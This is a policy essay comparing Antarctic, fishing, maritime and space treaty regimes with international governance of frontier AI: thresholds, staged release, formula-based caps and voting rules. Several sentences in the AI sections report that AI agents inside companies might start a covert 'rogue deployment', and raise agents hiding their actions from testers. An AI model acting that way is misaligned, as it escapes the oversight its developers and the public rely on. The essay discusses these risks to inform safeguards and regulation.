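Under this system, the toothfish fishery in the Ross Sea produced the evidence for its own regulation, but it grew about seventyfold before that evidence was in place. Catches rose from about 40 tonnes in 1997–98 to around 3,000 tonnes by 2005, when CCAMLR's scientists first had a full assessment of the stock. The fishery has kept its exploratory label ever since, which suggests that the label no longer reflects how much scientists know.

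### The mining convention and the ban that replaced it

States at first tried to regulate Antarctic mining before it began. The convention they concluded in 1988 would have let them open an area for mining only by consensus, and only once they had enough information to judge the effects. But companies could have started prospecting without approval from the convention's institutions. That would have created an industry with money to lose if governments later refused to allow mining.

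The convention needed the support of the states with territorial claims. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the *Bahía Paraíso*, ran aground near an American station and leaked fuel, and two months later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. Australia and France, both claimants, turned against the convention that year, which was enough to block it. In 1991 the Consultative Parties adopted the Madrid Protocol's mining ban instead.

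People often say that the ban expires in 2048, but it has no end date. Until 14 January 2048 the Consultative Parties can change it only unanimously. After that, any of them can call a conference to review it, and lifting the ban would then require:

- a vote by a majority of the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991;
- ratification by three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties, including all 26;
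- a binding set of rules on mining, already in force, for deciding which projects are acceptable.

Any one of the original 26 could therefore keep the ban in place by not ratifying. At American insistence, the protocol also lets a state leave on two years' notice if the conference votes to lift the ban but the change has not taken effect within three years.

A more recent agreement covers the central Arctic Ocean, where melting ice has opened waters that nobody had fished commercially. Ten parties, including the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, agreed in 2018 not to start commercial fishing there until they had the science to manage it. The ban runs for at least 16 years from 2021, while a joint research programme studies the stocks.

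Both bans came before the industry did. A simple calculation shows why this helps. A ban that lasts T years costs the benefits that people give up, B per year. It is worth having if

B × T < *p* × H,

where H is the harm and *p* is the chance that waiting prevents it. Nobody was mining Antarctica in 1991, so B was close to zero and even a small chance of serious damage justified the ban. No company had mines to close or miners to lay off either.

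The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Norway objected, which freed it from the rule, and has hunted minke whales commercially since 1993. Japan continued whaling under an exemption for research, then left the commission in 2019 to resume commercial hunting. The suspension still sharply reduced whaling, although most whaling companies had already closed for lack of whales.

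### A threshold that looks ahead

Frontier developers assess their own models much as governments assess their own Antarctic projects. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's specialists write a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the company's plans can go ahead. Capability thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research, take the place of the Antarctic tiers.

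Anthropic can meet that threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is for progress to become twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

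Progress of this kind multiplies, so doubling the pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally gets 3 times more compute and 3 times more efficiency each year, a combined gain of 9 times. At double the pace, the gain would be 81 times. This definition is far more exact than "minor or transitory", but people can still disagree about the measurement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version.

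The policy also lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. On 10 November the company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that it had met the threshold. It relied on its forecasts for later models and on how fast its work was advancing as a whole, not on what its existing models had shown. A day earlier it had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was unsure. The statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned a single model and the later one concerned the direction of the company's research.

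Anthropic had good reason to look ahead, because test scores lag behind the research that produces them and the company had already told investors that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by mid-July.

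However, outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish. An Antarctic evaluation is also a prediction, but every government can read the reasoning behind it and reply.

Crossing the threshold does not stop Anthropic from training models. The company plans ambitious security research, full logs of its critical AI development, closer study of its models' behaviour, and tests of its safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside hackers do. An earlier version of the policy would have required it to stop training unless it was certain that its AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped that pledge in February, partly because competitors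 would carry on. It has kept a narrower commitment. When it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety case.

The policy also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and its public version omits important information. Anthropic based its November decision on models that do not exist yet, so the policy, read literally, may not require this review until such a model exists.

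### Staged release

A staged release is the AI counterpart of an exploratory fishery. OpenAI used one in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February and the full one in November, after looking for misuse and finding no strong evidence of it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can go further by starting with a few vetted users and adding more as it learns how people use the model.

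CCAMLR's tagging method would transfer well to AI safeguards. Testers could plant M disguised attempts at misuse in a model's traffic and count the number, R, that the safeguards catch. If the safeguards also catch C real attempts, the total number of real attempts is again about M × C / R. For example, if the safeguards caught 150 of 200 planted attempts and 600 real ones, there were probably about 800 real attempts, of which the safeguards missed about 200. The planted attempts have to resemble the real ones, just as tagged fish must mix with the rest of the stock, but skilled attackers may use methods that the testers have not thought of. A regulator could wait to allow more users until the estimated number of missed attempts was low enough.

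Two differences weaken the comparison. A small catch does little damage, whereas one of a model's first thousand users could do a great deal. Regulators can also cut a fishery back if the data are bad, and a developer can likewise restrict access to a hosted model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after publication.

Staged release also doesn't address risks that begin inside the company. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluator's pilot study of four leading developers found that AI agents working inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The Madrid Protocol requires an assessment before work starts, not when a station opens. A comparable AI rule would require screening before a large training run and a fuller assessment before the company used the model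 internally.

### AI activities that nobody profits from yet

A general ban on training frontier models would be much more like the whaling case than the mining one. Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and commitments to buy $895.4 billion of compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). B in the inequality above is therefore very large, and companies that would lose heavily from a ban could lobby against it. The expected harm might still be larger than B, but governments would have to agree on estimates of *p* and H that experts dispute.

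AI that develops its own successors without people is closer to where Antarctic mining stood in 1991. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its whole research staff. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic, in its call for a global pause, treats this kind of autonomous development as the critical point, after which progress would no longer depend on the pace of human research. Researchers in the United States and China are discussing the same threshold, which is a modest reason for hope.

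The line is hard to draw, though. Companies already profit from AI that does part of their research, and each further step in automating it saves them money. The Antarctic ban has a milder form of this problem, because it exempts science. Russian ships have surveyed possible oil and gas deposits off Antarctica, and Russia calls the work scientific. But a drilling platform is easy to recognise, while a data centre looks the same from outside whether agents or people are designing the next model. A rule that a person must approve each training run would be clearer, but the person might sign without understanding what the agents had done.

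Control of nuclear weapons is a clearer case. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use them. No company earns money from handing that decision to AI, and neither government says it wants to. Like the promises in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the pledge required governments to give up little, and no inspections verify it. It could still become useful if weapons get faster and commanders want to automate the decision.

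### What foreign review of a model would add and expose

Foreign reviewers would want to protect their own countries from a model's misuse, an interest that developers and their home governments lack. They also know things that an American or Chinese tester may not, such as the weak points of their own hospitals and power grids, or how well safeguards work in their languages. Early access would give their countries time to repair those weak points. Government reviewers would also depend less on the developer's goodwill than METR does. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but the companies provide its access and the usage credits for its tests.

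Such a review would seldom stop a release, judging by the Antarctic record. It would be more likely to improve the tests and put the developer's reasons on record, and it could embarrass a government that ignored a serious objection. It would also have to be quick, because open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in cybersecurity by only six to seven months. By the end of a 15-month review, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is more realistic.

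The process would expose much more than an Antarctic draft does. A full description of a model's dangerous abilities could serve as a guide for attackers, and a reviewer with access to a model that is good at breaking into networks could use it to break into them. Governments could limit these risks by dividing up the material. The public would get a summary of the safety case, other governments would get the test results, and a small international team would question the model on the developer's own machines without holding the weights.

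Assessment before release would best start with open-weight models. Their developers intend to publish the weights anyway, so early review would only end their secrecy a few weeks sooner. It would also be the last chance to prevent the release.

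## Rules that change as evidence changes

Even a fast review of a model relies on tests and thresholds that governments agreed on earlier, and frontier AI can outgrow those within months. An international agreement therefore needs a way to change its rules without a new treaty each time. States in the commons regimes have tried four designs: a fixed treaty with changeable measures under it, a formula agreed in advance, changes that take effect unless enough states object, and voluntary guidelines.

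### A fixed treaty with changeable measures

States have never amended the articles of the Antarctic Treaty. Instead they revise the instruments that the Consultative Meeting adopts under it. Since 1995 these have been Measures, which become binding once states approve them; Decisions, which deal with the meeting's own business; and Resolutions, which are only recommendations.

*Decisions at the end of the world* (van Elteren, 2026) traces how 793 instruments from 1961 to 2025 build on one another. Many only mention an earlier instrument, so van Elteren separately counts those that amend, replace or retire one. These instruments made up 10 percent of new instruments before 1995, 21 percent from 1995 to 2004 and 66 percent from 2005 onwards.

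Part of this growth comes from a deadline in Annex V of the Madrid Protocol, which requires states to start reviewing each protected area's management plan at least every five years. A plan sets the area's boundaries, for instance around a penguin colony, and the conditions for entering it. Van Elteren examined 84 Measures from 1995 to 2012 that contained such plans. States first revised or replaced 54 percent of them after five years and another 12 percent after six, and left only eight untouched for twelve years. They revised instruments without a deadline far less often. About two-thirds of the Decisions and nearly four-fifths of the Resolutions from the same period went twelve years without any recorded change.

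Management plans also take effect more easily than other binding rules. A plan counts as approved 90 days after the meeting unless a Consultative Party objects or asks for more time, while most other Measures take effect only after every Consultative Party has approved them. This may help explain why every Measure since 2015 has concerned a particular site. The parties are still discussing a binding framework for tourism, and at their 2026 meeting they created two protected areas but failed to agree on special protection for the emperor penguin.

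Van Elteren offers two readings of this pattern. States may have retreated to routine upkeep, or clear subjects and fixed review dates may allow them to keep cooperating. The data cannot show which reading is right, because they record how often states revised a rule but not how much the revision mattered. Language models did much of the reading of the meeting reports. A separate method based on fixed text rules found 92 percent of the same links between instruments, which is reassuring, but people did not independently check the results.

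Van Elteren found no case since 1995 in which a Measure directly turned a Resolution into a binding rule, although some Measures cite Resolutions and may have drawn on them. Governments that start with voluntary AI commitments should not assume that binding ones will follow once states are used to them, as diplomats often hope.

An AI agreement could put lasting duties, such as registering and testing large models, in the treaty itself and leave the numbers and test lists to annexes. The European Union's AI Act already works roughly this way. The European Commission can change the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations without a new law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. The Antarctic record suggests adding a fixed review date, since states tend to leave a rule alone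 unless they are required to review it.

### The krill formula

States can also agree on a method of calculation and let new data change the result. CCAMLR does this for krill in the southern Atlantic, where nearly all krill fishing takes place. CCAMLR (2025) describes the method in a paper for its Scientific Committee. Scientists simulate the krill population over 20 years, many times over, drawing uncertain quantities such as the number of surviving young at random from plausible ranges. They then look for the share of the stock that vessels could take each year under two criteria:

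- γ<sub>1</sub> is the share at which the spawning stock has a 10 percent chance of falling below 20 percent of its unfished level at some point in the 20 years.
- γ<sub>2</sub> is the share at which the spawning stock, in the median simulation, ends the 20 years at 75 percent of its unfished level.

The 20 percent criterion protects the krill's ability to reproduce, and the 75 percent criterion leaves food for whales, seals and penguins. CCAMLR uses whichever share is lower and multiplies it by the estimated unfished biomass, B<sub>0</sub>:

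catch limit = min(γ<sub>1</sub>, γ<sub>2</sub>) × B<sub>0</sub>

In 2010 the best estimate of biomass was 60.3 million tonnes, and CCAMLR set the limit at 5.61 million tonnes a year, about 9.3 percent of that estimate.

Vessels may take far less than that, because a separate "trigger level" stops the fishery at 620,000 tonnes, about 11 percent of the calculated limit, until CCAMLR agrees on how to divide the catch among smaller areas. CCAMLR first used this figure in 1991. It is the sum of the largest catches that fleets had reported from each part of the region by then, so it is not based on the size of the stock. The calculated limit has changed three times since, from 1.5 million tonnes to 4.0 million in 2000, 3.47 million in 2007 and 5.61 million in 2010, while the trigger has stayed the same.

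The formula has therefore never restrained the fleet, so the health of the stock is little evidence of whether it works. The formula is also sensitive to its inputs. In 2022 the Scientific Committee endorsed a share of only 3.38 percent for the waters around the Antarctic Peninsula, using data on young krill from 12 surveys. If that share applied to the whole region, the limit would fall to about 2.0 million tonnes. The committee calculated new limits for the Peninsula, but its members disagreed on how to change the rules and could not give the commission agreed advice.

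CCAMLR's scientists have found a deeper problem with the 20 percent criterion. Krill numbers vary so much from year to year that the stock may have more than a 10 percent chance of falling below the 20 percent line even if nobody fishes. In that case no catch, however small, would satisfy the criterion. A formula that looks objective can give an absurd answer when its assumptions do not fit the natural variation.

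### What happened when the division of the catch lapsed

In 2009 CCAMLR divided the 620,000 tonnes so that vessels could not take all of it from one place. It allowed at most 25 percent from around the Peninsula, 45 percent each from around the South Orkney Islands and South Georgia, and 15 percent from around the South Sandwich Islands. These shares add up to more than 100 percent to give the fleet some choice. The division had an expiry date, and CCAMLR renewed it for one year at a time in 2021, 2022 and 2023. In 2024 its members could not agree to renew it again.

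| Area | Cap until the end of the 2024 season (tonnes) | Catch in 2024 | Catch in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
| Whole region | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

The catch near the Peninsula more than doubled, and vessels almost abandoned South Georgia. The fishery as a whole reached the trigger for the first time and closed at the start of August 2025, four months early. Twelve vessels fished in each season, so a larger fleet does not explain the change. A good year for krill may have contributed, but the lapse is the most likely reason so much of the catch came from one area.

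Nobody yet knows how much damage this did. The Scientific Committee had already said it had not evaluated the effects of concentrated fishing. The Fish Site, an aquaculture trade publication, notes that the trigger is less than one percent of the roughly 63 million tonnes of krill estimated by a 2019 survey. That estimate covers about 3.5 million square kilometres, but penguins feeding chicks depend on the krill within reach of their colony.

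At the 2025 meeting, Norway proposed raising the krill limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, while the European Union and others proposed a replacement for the lapsed division. Members adopted neither, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). The next season, the fishery reached its trigger on 12 August and again closed more than three months early, as Walters (2026) reported in *The krill crisis*.

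By then China and Norway, whose vessels had taken 89 percent of the 2025 catch, were promoting a package that combined larger krill harvests with a marine protected area. De Augustinis (2026), in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica*, quotes the head of the Norwegian company Aker BioMarine as hoping for decisions in October. The meeting ended on 30 October without new krill rules or protected areas (Heilprin, 2026, *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*), though Argentina and Chile advanced talks on the Peninsula reserve (Heath, 2026, *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*).

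The two krill rules had opposite defaults, which probably mattered more than the formula. The trigger stays in force until members agree on something better, so a state that wants to catch more has to negotiate. The division of the catch expired unless members renewed it, and any state that wanted fewer restrictions could end it by withholding agreement. A limit on AI would also need a default, and one that continues until replaced would give the states and companies it restrains a reason to help write its replacement. That incentive has limits, however, since the krill fishery has closed early twice and members have not yet reached an agreement.

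### Changes that take effect unless states object

The International Maritime Organization used to have trouble updating its safety rules. Under the 1960 version of the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to explicitly accept a change before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Few governments were strongly opposed, but most had more urgent business than ratifying them.

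The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, under which silence counts as consent. A change to most of its technical rules goes through these steps:

1. A committee of the organisation adopts the change by a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting.
2. The committee sets an acceptance period of at least one year. If it sets none, the period is two years.
3. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object within that period, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
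4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that did not object.

The shortest possible time from adoption to effect is therefore about 18 months. MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, has similar objection thresholds but allows a ten-month acceptance period, which brings the total to 16 months. After the wreck of the *Erika* in December 1999, governments adopted a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers in April 2001, and it took effect in September 2002. New security rules that followed the attacks of September 2001 took effect in July 2004, about 19 months after governments adopted them.

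Most of the delay in both cases came after governments had agreed the text. Some of this delay is useful because owners need time to refit ships and train crews. For the same reason, the organisation now normally brings SOLAS changes into force only once every four years, with exceptions for urgent ones. AI developers would need less time. A company can add a test to its evaluations in weeks, so a 90-day acceptance period, like the one for Antarctic management plans, would be more suitable.

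Tacit acceptance works much better when states are inattentive than when they disagree. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for their greenhouse gas emissions. Changes to the articles of SOLAS, unlike changes to its technical rules, still require explicit acceptance. A treaty on frontier AI could use tacit acceptance to update reporting forms, test lists and perhaps thresholds, but states would probably insist on explicit consent to anything that stopped a company from training a model.

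The tonnage threshold would also need rethinking. The three largest ship registries could not defeat a change without support from other states. If states weighted objections by computing power instead of tonnage, one country could block a change alone. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers Epoch tracked.

### Guidelines and a proposed conference for space

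States have revised space law more slowly than either Antarctic or maritime rules. The UN has produced no major space treaty since the Moon Agreement of 1979, and COPUOS, the UN's space committee, has worked through voluntary guidelines adopted by consensus. A working group began on the most ambitious set, on the long-term sustainability of space activities, in 2010, and the committee adopted its 21 guidelines in 2019. They cover matters such as sharing data on orbits and limiting debris.

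States agreed on the text of the guidelines but do not follow them uniformly. In interviews for *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025), officials from several national space agencies said they follow the guidelines when the benefits seem to justify the cost. National regulators have sometimes moved faster than the UN. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a rule that operators must remove the satellites it licenses from low orbit within five years of the end of their mission, down from 25.

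Sandler attributes part of the stagnation to timing. States wrote the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, a few years before environmental treaties began to include regular conferences of the parties, so it has no built-in review. Amending it now would mean reconciling more than 110 parties who want different things, from property rights on the Moon to limits on weapons. He proposes adding a conference that would interpret the existing text without changing it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, lawyers interpreting a treaty take into account any later agreement among the parties about its meaning. Such an agreement needs no ratification, so it would not have to pass the US Senate. In 2025 the International Court of Justice indicated that decisions of the UN climate conference can affect treaty interpretation in this way.

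The conference could start with terms that states have already accepted. The Outer Space Treaty requires them to act with "due regard" for one another's interests, and the parties could declare that due regard includes following the 2019 debris guidelines. They could also define the "continuing supervision" that governments owe over private operators, or the standard of care that a victim must show a satellite owner failed to meet in order to prove fault. Sandler would leave harder questions, such as mining and weapons, for later meetings.

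The legal argument is sound, but Sandler acknowledges that states could already reach such an agreement in any forum, including COPUOS, if they wanted to. They have kept the guidelines voluntary, and some accepted them for that reason. Consensus might disappear if a conference tried to make the same guidelines binding. Sandler replies that regular meetings attract public pressure and build trust among the lawyers and engineers who keep attending. The climate conferences show that regular meetings can produce many rules, but their record on emissions is much weaker, which he attributes to the cost of changing whole energy systems. Removing dead satellites costs far less, though operators would still have to pay for it.

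An AI treaty could include a conference from the start, as the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does, instead of having to add one later. The yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't serve as that conference yet because there is no treaty on frontier AI for it to interpret. A conference would also make vague wording less of a problem, because states could agree now that developers must take "adequate" precautions and decide each year what counts as adequate.

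### The krill rule applied to compute

Of the four designs, a formula looks the most suited to a fast-moving technology, because the result could change without new negotiations. The following illustration, with invented numbers, applies the krill rule to a cap on the compute in a single training run. Two criteria would set the cap:

- C<sub>1</sub> is the largest run with an estimated chance of catastrophe of no more than 1 in 1,000.
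- C<sub>2</sub> is the largest run whose resulting model existing safeguards could reliably control in tests.

Suppose scientists put C<sub>1</sub> at 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations and C<sub>2</sub> at 2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and the largest run so far used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The cap would be C<sub>2</sub>, the lower of the two estimates. As with the krill trigger, governments might also set an interim ceiling of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and keep it until they agreed on how to inspect larger runs.

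The calculation is easy, but nobody has a defensible way to estimate C<sub>1</sub>. Krill scientists argue about the inputs to a population model whose structure they broadly share. AI researchers have no comparable model for estimating the chance of catastrophe from the size of a training run. Two experts might both think that the danger rises in proportion to compute. If one puts the chance of catastrophe from a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 1 in 100,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, the first would set the cap at 10<sup>28</sup> and the second at 10<sup>26</sup>, a hundredfold difference. The 2022 revision of the Peninsula's krill share, by contrast, was less than threefold, and scientists could trace it to survey data. An expert who thought that existing models already exceeded the 1 in 1,000 limit would allow no new runs, much as the 20 percent criterion might allow no krill fishing.

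Compute also changes its meaning over time. A tonne of krill caught in 2031 will feed as many penguins as a tonne caught in 2026, but developers learn to get more ability from the same number of operations. In the example in Anthropic's own policy, efficiency triples each year. If it kept doing so, a run of C operations after t years would be worth

C × 3<sup>t</sup>

of today's operations. After five years the multiplier would be 243, so a fixed cap of 10<sup>26</sup> would allow models that would need about 2.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations today. To hold ability constant, governments would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup>. A hundred chips of the kind in the earlier inspection example could perform that many operations in about four months, and a site of that size is very hard to find from its power use. Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers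 need compute to try out new methods, but nobody knows by how much.

Governments could correct for some of this drift. Each year an expert body could measure how much compute developers need to reach a fixed set of test scores, then adjust the cap, much as statisticians correct wages for inflation. The body would need to know the most efficient methods in use, which are among companies' most closely guarded secrets. It would also need new tests as models reached top scores on the old ones, and the results would then no longer be comparable between years. Without a better risk model, the interim ceiling is the part of the krill rule most worth borrowing, because it can be set from a record of past activity without agreement on the danger.

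### When to relax a limit

A government asked to accept a cap on AI will want to know how the cap ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how this would work in a hypothetical agreement among the NATO states and China that limits training compute and raises the limit in steps. Finke looked at eight comparable arrangements, including nuclear arms treaties, the 1922 naval treaty and the ozone agreements, and found none that sets out conditions for success that would end it entirely. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

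Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria, in order of importance: how accurately they reflect the danger, how much freedom they leave to states, how easily others can verify them, and whether they have worked before. The conditions that are easiest to verify tend to be poor guides to safety. It is easy to verify that five years have passed, for example, but that is no evidence that AI has become safe to develop. A period without serious incidents is somewhat better evidence, but it is a weak guide to the safety of more powerful models, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident deliberately.

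Proof that safeguards work would be a much more relevant condition, but it is hard to specify what would count as proof. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours, and none of them defeated it in all ten test cases. When its developers opened it to a public challenge, several people defeated it in all ten within five days. A rule that relaxed the limit on the basis of the first test would have done so too soon.

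A decision by a council of experts would still be political, because governments could read the same evidence differently. One might worry mainly about mass unemployment and another about AI that escapes human control. Finke therefore recommends settling the conditions for relaxing restrictions later. The restrictions would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out what progress would be needed in addressing rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to approve its proposals. If they could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

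A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the risk that a country outside the agreement starts building a large data centre. The fastest such build so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the limit while an outsider caught up.

Delaying the hardest decision is reasonable, since nobody can write good conditions today. But the agreement would lapse after five years unless the parties acted, as the division of the krill catch did, so a party that wanted to resume unrestricted training could wait. Companies could stockpile chips in the meantime, a risk Finke raises about any fixed end date. A better default would keep the last agreed limit in force until the parties approved a replacement, while preserving the right to withdraw. Some governments might refuse to join on those terms,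 but a member that wanted to escape the limit would have to withdraw openly, which would do some damage to its reputation.

Better data and algorithms would make a fixed cap less restrictive every year, so the organisation would need the power to propose lower limits as well as higher ones. Otherwise, the agreement could have little effect long before anyone met to relax it.

### Revision times and the pace of AI

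The UN panel's estimate that task complexity doubles every four to seven months gives a rough way to compare the speed of different procedures.

| Change | Time in months | Doublings of task complexity in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Krill catches in a five-day period reach the CCAMLR secretariat | About 0.25 | Fewer than 0.1 |
| New plan for an Antarctic protected area takes effect after adoption | 3 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
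| Amendment to MARPOL takes effect after adoption | At least 16 | 2.3 to 4 |
| Amendment to SOLAS takes effect after adoption | At least 18 | 2.6 to 4.5 |
| Scheduled review of an Antarctic plan, or the first phase of Finke's agreement | 60 | 9 to 15 |
| Space sustainability guidelines, from working group to adoption | About 108 | 15 to 27 |

Even if a new list of AI tests took effect in MARPOL's 16 months, models by then could handle tasks 5 to 16 times as complex as when governments adopted the list. The table also leaves out negotiations before adoption, which often take longer. The trend may not continue at this rate, and a rule about keeping records will go out of date more slowly than one about a particular ability. Even so, a procedure that requires a new international decision for each new danger is unlikely to keep up.

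The krill fishery closes quickly because the commission decided in advance what catch would trigger a closure. Vessels report their catch every five days, and when the total reaches the trigger, the secretariat closes the fishery without asking the commission to meet. Because of the reporting delay, the fleet exceeded the trigger by about 4,900 tonnes in 2025, or less than one percent.

Governments could prepare similar responses for AI. They might agree, for example, that if any developer's model can take over a defended computer network in a standard test, every developer with a comparable model must restrict access to it within a week. A technical body would run the test, and the yearly conference would revise the list of tests and responses. An overshoot could matter far more than it does with krill, because a model that becomes public during that week stays public. Governments would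 therefore have to set the trigger well below the level of real danger.

Prepared responses cover only the dangers that somebody thought to list. For an unforeseen danger, such as agents that hide their actions from the people testing them, governments would need a temporary restriction that a small body could impose within days. It could last 90 days, long enough for an emergency meeting. If extending it required a unanimous vote, a single state could block the extension. The restriction could instead continue until a majority voted to lift it, but states would then have to trust the body that imposed it.

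## Who joins, who votes and who can block

Governments will give an international body emergency powers over AI only if they accept who belongs to it and how it votes. The commons regimes had to attract states that distrusted one another, and usually did so by leaving a dispute unresolved or giving every member a veto. Both concessions caused lasting problems.

### Setting the claims aside

In 1948 the United States proposed that the states with claims in Antarctica run the continent jointly. Most of them refused. Julio Escudero, a Chilean lawyer, suggested instead that everyone leave the legal position unchanged for a few years while scientists continued their work. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty made a version of this idea permanent by freezing the claims. It also protects any grounds a state may have for a future claim, but bars states from making new claims or enlarging old ones while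 the treaty is in force.

The rule that new activity can neither support nor weaken a claim did the most to end the rivalry. Before the treaty, a hut or a post office was evidence of occupation, so one state's expedition gave its rivals a reason to send their own. Under the treaty, a government could let a rival build a station nearby without weakening its own legal position. In 1978 Argentina arranged for a child to be born at its Esperanza base, but the birth did not legally strengthen its claim. *Astronomy in Antarctica* (2010) counts it as a measure of the treaty's success that a large sector of West Antarctica remains unclaimed.

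The drawback is that some basic questions have no agreed answer. If one tourist assaults another in the area that Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom all claim, all three could say that their law applies, as could the tourists' home countries. Claimants also have to protect their positions without provoking anyone. In 2004 Australia sent a UN commission its data on the limits of its continental shelf, including the shelf off its Antarctic claim, but asked the commission not to act on the Antarctic part for the time being. This preserved Australia's claim without requiring other states to respond to it.

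### Earning a vote through research

Article IX of the Antarctic Treaty gives the twelve original signatories a permanent right to take part in decisions. A state that joins later has that right only while it shows its interest in Antarctica through "substantial research activity", for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

Poland was the first to qualify for a vote, in 1977. India and Brazil followed in 1983 and China in 1985. The timing helped the treaty, because in 1983 Malaysia began a campaign at the UN General Assembly against what it saw as a rich countries' club. Several of the largest developing countries now had a vote under the treaty and little reason to replace it. The campaign faded, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011, though without a vote.

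The research test also encouraged states to build stations whether or not science needed them. About ten countries have one on King George Island, which is among the easiest places in Antarctica to reach. The Netherlands qualified in 1990 without building a station, by working from Poland's. States that cannot afford a polar programme can attend meetings and submit papers, but only Consultative Parties adopt decisions, as *Attention shapes collective decisions for the Antarctic global commons* (2026) explains.

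A country that meets the research test may still not be admitted, because admission requires consensus among the existing Consultative Parties. Canada and Belarus have applied in recent years without success, and Ferrada describes the question as deadlocked in 2026. The war in Ukraine is probably a bigger reason for this than the quality of either country's science.

### The price of consensus

CCAMLR's Ross Sea reserve shows that members can agree on a large protected area by consensus, but that it can take years. Negotiations began in 2012. The United States and New Zealand, which sponsored the proposal, revised it several times. They met China's concerns in 2015 and Russia's remaining concerns in 2016, when CCAMLR adopted the proposal. The reserve covers about 1.55 million square kilometres, but it allows some fishing and will expire after 35 years unless members agree to renew it.

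A similar effort in East Antarctica has so far failed. Its sponsors cut their proposal from seven areas in 2012 to three in 2015, but in 2025 it was still a draft. By then Russia wanted to split it into three proposals, and China questioned the baseline data. CCAMLR has not created any reserve since the one in the Ross Sea, although members have also proposed reserves in the Weddell Sea and around the Antarctic Peninsula.

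The proposal to list the emperor penguin as a specially protected species has had a similar history at the Antarctic Treaty meetings. In 2022 all but one member of the Committee for Environmental Protection supported it. At the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, China again called the listing premature, with Russia's support, and an overwhelming majority could not override them, according to van Elteren. China does support some protection for the penguins, and in 2025 it co-sponsored a revised management plan for their colony at Amanda Bay.

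The contrast between the colony plan and the listing fits a wider pattern. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (Van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) classified 366 proposals from working papers that states submitted to the Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991. The meetings immediately adopted 80 percent of the proposals that revised an existing arrangement, but only 38 percent of those that would have created a new one. Adjusting for differences such as the period and the type of subject reduced the gap from 42 percentage points to 28.

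Most of the new proposals that failed at their first meeting were not refused outright. The parties deferred 30 percent or referred them elsewhere and agreed to 24 percent without adopting a formal instrument, while the records show a failure to agree in only 7 percent. Among proposals that sought an instrument and could be followed for longer, 97 percent of revisions and 83 percent of new arrangements produced one within two meetings. The gap between those two rates is uncertain and falls within the margin of error under some ways of coding the data. The usual drawback of consensus in Antarctica is therefore delay, though the most contested proposals can wait for more than a decade.

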